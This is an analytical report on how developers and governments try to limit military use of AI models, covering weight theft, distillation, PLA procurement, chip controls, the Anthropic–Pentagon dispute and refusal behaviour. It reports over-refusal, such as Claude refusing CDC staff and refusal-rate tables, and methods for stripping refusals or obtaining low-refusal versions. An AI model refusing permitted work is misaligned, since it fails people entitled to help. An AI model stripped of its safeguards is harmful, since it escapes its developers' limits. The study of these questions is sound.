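Account checks don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. A thief with enough computers can run the model for years and train away its refusals, as with an open-weight model. To prevent theft, a developer can limit the number of staff who can read the weights, encrypt the files, cap the amount of data that can leave the machines that run the model, and watch for unusual copying. When several cloud companies host a model, each place that stores the weights needs the same protection. These measures matter most against a state intelligence service, which may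 have both the skill to steal a model and the computers to run it, but they don't restrict an army that already has an account.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well this security works. Even the developer may not notice that someone has copied the files, and a developer that does notice has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

US export law no longer has a specific control on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department brought certain closed models under export control, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Four months later the department announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that included this control, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change mainly affects lawful transfers, such as moving a model to a foreign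 data centre, because someone stealing the weights would not have applied for a licence.

### False accounts, resale and distillation

Some companies resell access to hosted models, so a blocked user may not need to steal anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 false Claude accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. An army that buys from such a reseller may appear in the developer's records only as one of these false accounts. The number of banned accounts then reflects how busy the reseller is, but gives very little information about who its customers are.

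Developers can also use resold access for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic holds records that nobody else can see, and it says other companies corroborated some of its findings. But it competes with all three firms and used its report to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

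Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is therefore that the companies lacked permission, since they were in a region where it does not sell and opened accounts under false pretences.

The connection to armed forces is less direct. Anthropic warns that foreign developers can pass distilled capabilities to military and intelligence agencies, but it documents no case in which one did. McFaul and Bresnick provide part of the connection, having found PLA units asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, so the headline figure of 16 million exchanges is a poor guide to what the PLA gained. DeepSeek's small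 share doesn't prove that the PLA gained little, because a few well-chosen exchanges could be worth more than millions of routine ones.

Distillation weakens an access control even if no soldier opens an account. It improves the substitutes that blocked users turn to, so they recover a larger share of their use with less delay. Closing the accounts used for distillation does not remove what the distilled model has already learned. The delay can also be short because distillation can begin soon after a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

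### Who sells AI to the PLA

A private company can also buy or build AI in its own name and supply the result to an army. The best public evidence on such suppliers comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, found 1,560 winning organisations, and classified the 338 that had won at least two contracts. "AI-related" is broad here and covers drones, training simulators and logistics systems as well as language models.

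| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Known value of their contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors, which are companies that report no state ownership, make up 72% of the classified suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state firms or research institutions with defence ties, and state firms won well over half of the known contract value. Only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more contracts. The PLA thus buys most heavily from a few established suppliers but also uses hundreds of small private firms.

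A developer that screens customers against a list of known defence companies would miss most other suppliers. The great majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and most are small. Universities are hard to screen too. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their links to the defence sector, rated 14 of the 51 universities with two or more awards as medium or low risk and had not listed another eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts.

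Ownership records can also mislead. iFlytek Digital, the private vendor with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek, which had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were behind the new owners. Someone who checked only for a corporate parent would have found nothing wrong. McFaul and colleagues had to classify companies by what they said about themselves, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. A sales team approving thousands of accounts is unlikely to classify its customers more reliably.

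These findings help explain why Anthropic's rule excludes Chinese companies in general. If a developer can't tell the PLA's suppliers from ordinary firms, it can cover all the suppliers only by refusing the ordinary firms too. This covers a larger share of military use, but it shuts out schools, hospitals and businesses with no military connection. It still fails when a supplier buys through a reseller or a disguised company abroad.

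The sample of awards is good evidence that military buyers are hard to recognise, but it does not show how many of them have used an American hosted model. The awards name suppliers and products but seldom the underlying AI models, and the sample leaves out classified contracts.

### Comparing chips, which are physical

The United States also restricts exports of the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large models. Chips are easier to control than models in one important way, because nobody can copy them. Each chip has to be made in a factory, and smugglers have to physically move every one they want. But a seller can't switch off a chip that reaches the wrong buyer, the way a developer can close a user's account.

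The PLA has tried to obtain these chips anyway. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests, made between 2023 and 2026, for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with two Chinese language models. Other units tried to rent computing time. In a July 2024 notice, one unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Renting would let the unit use the chips without owning them, much as a customer uses a hosted model.

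However, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but the evidence doesn't refute everything he said. The requests don't show that the units received the chips. They also don't show that the PLA as a whole depends on them, since the scale of use is unknown. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that many of the notices require domestic technology.

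Chip controls also rely on the identity checks that make access control difficult. Since 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary needs a licence too, as US government guidance has confirmed (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). When the government eased exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military users, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list remote users in China and certain other countries (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The exporter can count the chips it sells, but it relies on the buyer to find out who uses them.

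In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to remote access. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

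"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The sixteen that the PLA laboratory wanted are about 2% of that. The rule may therefore hinder a Chinese company that trains large models abroad, which could eventually weaken the models available to the PLA. But a small military project could rent what it needs from a data centre below the threshold. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

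### Telling a working control from a moved user

Counts of closed accounts do not reveal displacement, so an assessor needs to look at what blocked users do next.

A lasting rise in the price of resold accounts, like the premium that Russia paid for restricted goods, suggests that access has become scarcer, though growing demand could also raise the price. If military units that used to ask for the latest model begin to accept an older one, or postpone the project, the control has probably hindered them. The strongest evidence would come from introducing a check country by country and finding that suspected military accounts fell where it applied, without increasing among resellers or in neighbouring countries.

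Displacement can also be detected. If a developer closes a group of accounts and similar activity returns within days under new names, the users have kept their access. A sudden rise in new companies signing up from a nearby supported country is another warning sign. Chip regulators appear to have seen something similar, because the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Anthropic published its distillation report five months after its ownership rule. Some of the activity may predate the rule, since the report does not date all of it, but MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it.

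Procurement notices that name a substitute are harder to interpret. A PLA unit that asks for DeepSeek may have lost access to Claude, or it may never have wanted a foreign model on a military network. The control changed the unit's choice of model only in the first case. To tell which happened, an assessor would need to know what the unit used or asked for before the control began.

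## Judging usage policies, licences and contracts: what a written limit can hold

Identity checks cannot stop an army with authorised access to a model from using it for a purpose the developer forbids. Developers try to prevent such uses through public policies, licences and contracts. The best-documented test of these written limits is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models.

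### Who can enforce a written limit

Written limits differ mainly in whom they bind and in what a developer can do about a breach.

| Form of limit | Whom it binds | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Only the company, for as long as it likes | Nothing, since no customer has promised anything |
| Public terms of service | Every customer who accepts them | Close the account or sue |
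| Licence on an open-weight model | Everyone who downloads it | Sue, if it can find the user |
| Standard federal contract | The developer and the government | Keep supplying the model and claim money later |
| Other transaction agreement | The developer and the government | Use whatever remedy it negotiated |
| Agreement with an integrator | The developer and the integrator | Pursue the integrator, perhaps with no claim on the army |

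*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains why the US government is an unusual customer. Under a standard federal contract, it can order changes or end the deal for its own convenience. A supplier that accuses the government of breaking the terms normally has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and usually gets money if it wins. Other transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon uses for prototypes, fall outside this disputes process. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was one of these. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, adds that outsiders often don't know which type of agreement a company has signed, so they can't tell whether the company's limits are enforceable.

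Palantir and the other integrators that supplied Claude to the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage policy for defence work. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic's legal complaint might have been against an integrator rather than the military.

A developer can also threaten to withdraw its model, but withdrawal would end the permitted uses too, and the forbidden use would already have happened. The government might not allow the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop.

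Anthropic could not have detected a breach by itself. The company said it cannot monitor or control its deployed models, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the limits on Pentagon work "purely contractual". Compliance therefore depended on officials choosing to follow the terms. The terms still had some force, since government lawyers read contracts, and the Pentagon would probably not have spent months trying to remove two clauses it felt free to ignore. But if a classified unit had ignored them, outsiders might not have found out.

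### Companies loosened their own limits

In 2018, after staff protested, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, so the military use that staff had objected to went ahead without Google.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until January 2024, when it removed the phrase. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to supply AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts both changes. The companies made these promises to the public, so they could drop them without a customer's consent.

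Anthropic also loosened its terms but kept more of them. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

A usage policy that bans every military use when it is assessed may still have little effect over five years, because the company can remove the ban once defence work becomes attractive.

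### What the companies agreed to build

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications included "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

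The agreements also provided for a close exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describe what their next models might do, forecast the risks of their products and take part in crisis simulations. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on deploying it responsibly. One shared aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

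Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have placed on the Pentagon. The records show that all four companies agreed to help the Pentagon fight, but not that Anthropic had agreed to the uses it later refused. "Autonomous systems" could mean a drone that carries supplies or a weapon that a person supervises. Anthropic maintains that its Pentagon contracts never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but outsiders cannot check this because of the redactions.

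### How two limits became a national dispute

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address".

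On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the strategy memorandum that turned the Pentagon's negotiating position into a general rule. It required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an any-lawful-use clause within 180 days. According to Tillipman, the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing later proposed a similar rule for its own contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the Pentagon did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense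 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, his technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the appeals court. (The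 California court dates the order to 5 March.)

The Pentagon's central argument is that elected governments should set the rules for their armed forces. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, warns in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* of the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael's testimony about the negotiations supports this worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Commanders can plan around a fixed rule, but not around an exception that the company might refuse. The California court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had written that military decisions belong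 to the Pentagon.

Even someone who wants elected governments to decide may object to an any-lawful-use clause. If Congress has not legislated on a new kind of surveillance, the clause permits it. If the law is unclear, the Pentagon's own officials interpret it first, and a company that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Castro argues that Congress should set the boundaries rather than leave them to executive pressure or private contract terms.

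Contracts could still help set limits. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends that governments use their purchasing to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements, and so influence how companies design military AI. This would answer the objection that companies are making the rules, because the government would write the limits itself. But this approach works only if the government wants limits, and Hegseth tells officials in his memorandum to remove them.

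### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memorandum justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

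The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read it as a law against covert attacks, which does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. It had also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

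Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had declined some tasks for government users. A disagreement about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. It also held that the Pentagon had treated the company fairly by notifying it promptly and letting it contest the decision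 afterwards.

The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent, as "sabotage" does. The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. These passages come from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling.

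The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert". They also disagreed about the facts. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was retaliating for criticism, while Katsas saw an ordinary refusal to agree on terms. The two judges also gave different weight to what appears to be the same overseas operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor, nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

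Some of the majority's concern would apply to any supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

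Anthropic's defenders argue that a supplier may choose what it sells and on what terms. Neither court denied this, and Lin added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The dispute is over what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor, which would have ended the relationship without a designation. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon had not mentioned this problem in its original justification and existing rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, though, a supplier that insists on its terms may lose sales for contractors' defence work as well as its own contract.

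On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They pointed out that only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under the 2018 law, so its reading applies nationwide (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government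 was expected to appeal against Lin's decision too.

A complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits. Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and no court has been asked to make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. The litigation will decide how severely the government can punish a supplier for refusing its demands, which will affect how many suppliers are willing to refuse.

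### Who replaced Claude, and on what terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

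These limits resemble Anthropic's but are weaker. The weapons clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court cases that this is probably wrong. The paper draws on only the extracts that OpenAI chose to release, and the full contract might contain a clearer provision.

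Tillipman finds a similar weakness in the surveillance clause. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign network and it also produces profiles of the Americans who contacted that network. The Pentagon could say that it did not "intentionally" conduct domestic surveillance. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, control of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. This summary omits qualifications in the published clauses.

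OpenAI has said that it can also enforce its limits technically, because the model stays in the cloud under its control and cleared staff remain involved. If its safeguards block a lawful request, it is unclear whether the safeguards or the any-lawful-use clause would prevail. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract The Intercept obtained. Draft documents in the same release, which both sides say never took effect, included a request that OpenAI keep refusals to a minimum. The contract also lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

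Less is known about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. The Intercept found no oversight section in their documents, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which may contain one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted to staff that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but a competitor's guess should not count as evidence of xAI's terms.

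In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI) and the start-up Reflection (DW). One of the seven companies secured language requiring human oversight when the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and respect for constitutional rights, according to an unnamed source in The Commercial Dispatch. That week hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, warning that they might never learn of harmful uses (Miami Herald). Google signed, although a staff protest in 2018 had ended its work on Maven.

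The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to describe the change as a success. The 90% was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether it was a share of users, programmes or requests.

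Reports conflict on whether the removal was complete in October. Early that month the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly uses Mythos for cyber operations. Both reports could be accurate if the Pentagon counts only the Claude models on its ordinary classified networks and not the NSA's use of Mythos.

### What the limits prevented, delayed and cost

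No public evidence shows that Anthropic's limits stopped a particular operation. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the limits had little to prevent in 2026. They might have mattered later, under other officials or in a more desperate war. The Pentagon's determination to remove them suggests it wanted to keep the option. Anthropic's refusal to remove the limits kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but staff could use other companies' models there.

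The limits did not restrict most combat uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, after Hegseth announced the ban, US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This would not have breached either limit as long as people made the final decisions. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

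Military use also did not fall while the Pentagon changed suppliers. Claude stayed in service until its replacements were ready. Anthropic had offered to make the handover smooth, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. If Michael's estimate is right, the Pentagon had recovered at least nine-tenths of its classified use by September. By the formula for net reduction, the lasting reduction in overall military use is therefore close to zero. Nobody can calculate the reduction for the two forbidden uses, because outsiders do not know whether the Pentagon would have attempted them with Claude or will attempt them with another model.

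Changing suppliers took more than six months, which suggests that a model is slower to replace when contractors have built their systems around it. A supplier could have used this delay as leverage once. But Michael called depending on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now has several on its classified networks, so the next company to refuse will probably be easier to replace.

Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The forecast was Anthropic's own,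 and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. An injunction in March suspended many of the measures, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling renewed the pressure, and lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The Pentagon's losses are harder to estimate. It had to move its systems during a war, and trade associations told the court that contractors faced cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and products they would have to redesign. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so his account does not prove that the replacement models are worse.

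The replacement of Claude supports the argument that one company's limit fails unless others share it. A shared limit is harder to maintain when there are more suppliers. Suppose each of seven suppliers has an 80% chance of keeping a certain limit for the next few years, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all seven keep it is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Even if each has a 95% chance, the combined chance is only about 70%. Real decisions are not independent, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its defence business may give in sooner.

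One company's refusal can also lead a competitor to adopt limits. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI added its surveillance clause within days. Anthropic's refusal probably led OpenAI to put this limit in writing, although the limit is weaker than Anthropic's and the Pentagon interprets it.

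A refusal is also more effective when the customer has no good alternative. The Pentagon could do without Claude because ChatGPT and Grok did much the same work. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, which then had no public equal in cyber operations. If Anthropic asked for its two limits in those talks, the government had a much stronger reason to accept them.

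## Judging refusals and monitoring in hosted models: whether forbidden use is stopped or seen

A ban in a contract does not stop a user from typing a forbidden request, but the developer of a hosted model can train it to decline such requests, or monitor use and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Both methods work best on the developer's own public service. An army that buys a model can ask for a version that refuses less, and can run it where the developer cannot monitor its use.

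### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. The developer then trains it on requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. Later, people or other models compare several replies to the same request, and the training rewards the one they prefer. The model becomes likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse. Because it has learned this tendency rather than a list of banned tasks, it will sometimes decline a harmless request that resembles those examples, or help with a forbidden one that doesn't.

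Anthropic trains Claude partly on general principles. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan, quoted by the D.C. Circuit, gives the example of "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". Anthropic has also disabled particular tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons.

A request for help with a nerve agent is fairly easy to recognise, and few people have a good reason to make one. Most military work is much harder to tell apart from civilian work. Summarising forty intelligence reports takes the same skill as summarising insurance claims, and a traffic planner may want vehicles labelled in satellite images, as a targeting cell does. The model can't check who is asking. If it refused all such labelling requests, it would fail the traffic planner, and the targeting cell could use a specialised vision system instead.

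Some limits also depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic forbids fully autonomous weapons but accepts targeting work in which a person makes the final decision. Claude could produce the same list of targets in both cases, and it has no way to check whether an officer will review the list or a weapon will act on it directly. Refusals are therefore best suited to preventing a few recognisable uses, and they do little to prevent military use altogether.

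### How often models refuse military requests

According to the D.C. Circuit, Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". One of these was probably a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from CDC staff, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Those refusals blocked a customer Anthropic wanted to serve, so they are poor evidence that Claude's restrictions block forbidden military use.

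Published tests give actual refusal rates. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. These were questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model seemed likely to refuse. The team then repeated the test with 1,500 variations that other AI models had written.

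| Model | Refused: veterans' questions | Refused: AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 33.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 83.5% |

The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for soldiers and benefits if ordinary models seem to refuse too much. Their choice of questions also raised the refusal rates. But they asked every model the same questions, so the differences between models are still informative. A user whom GPT 5.2 refuses could get many of the same answers from DeepSeek R1. A model's settings can matter too. With its reasoning switched off, Grok 4.1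 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions, half its rate with reasoning on.

Other questions produce almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Refusal rates ranged from zero to about 1.7%. The team had checked the questions by hand to keep out violent content, but a few models still refused questions with terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 refused the least of the public models in EdgeRunner's test, but here it was one of the less reliable models and refused questions in nine of the twelve categories.

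Neither set of questions resembles an army's ordinary mix of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of the most sensitive requests and 1% of the rest, and that those sensitive requests make up 5% of an army's use. It then refuses 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.7% of all requests. This would achieve very little for someone who opposes all military use, but much more for someone who wants to prevent only the most sensitive uses, at least until users rephrase their requests or change models.

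Refusals also cause problems for those who want to supply their own side's forces. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A model that refuses to explain an attack may leave an authorised user less safe without hindering the attacker.

### Versions that refuse less

Developers can give governments a different model from the one they offer the public. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. According to the California court, the CDC ran into refusals because it was using the commercial Claude instead. Users of the public service, including foreign soldiers with false accounts, are therefore the most likely to meet refusals, while the military of the developer's own country may meet far fewer.

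The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The work it lists for OpenAI includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to this version of the contract.

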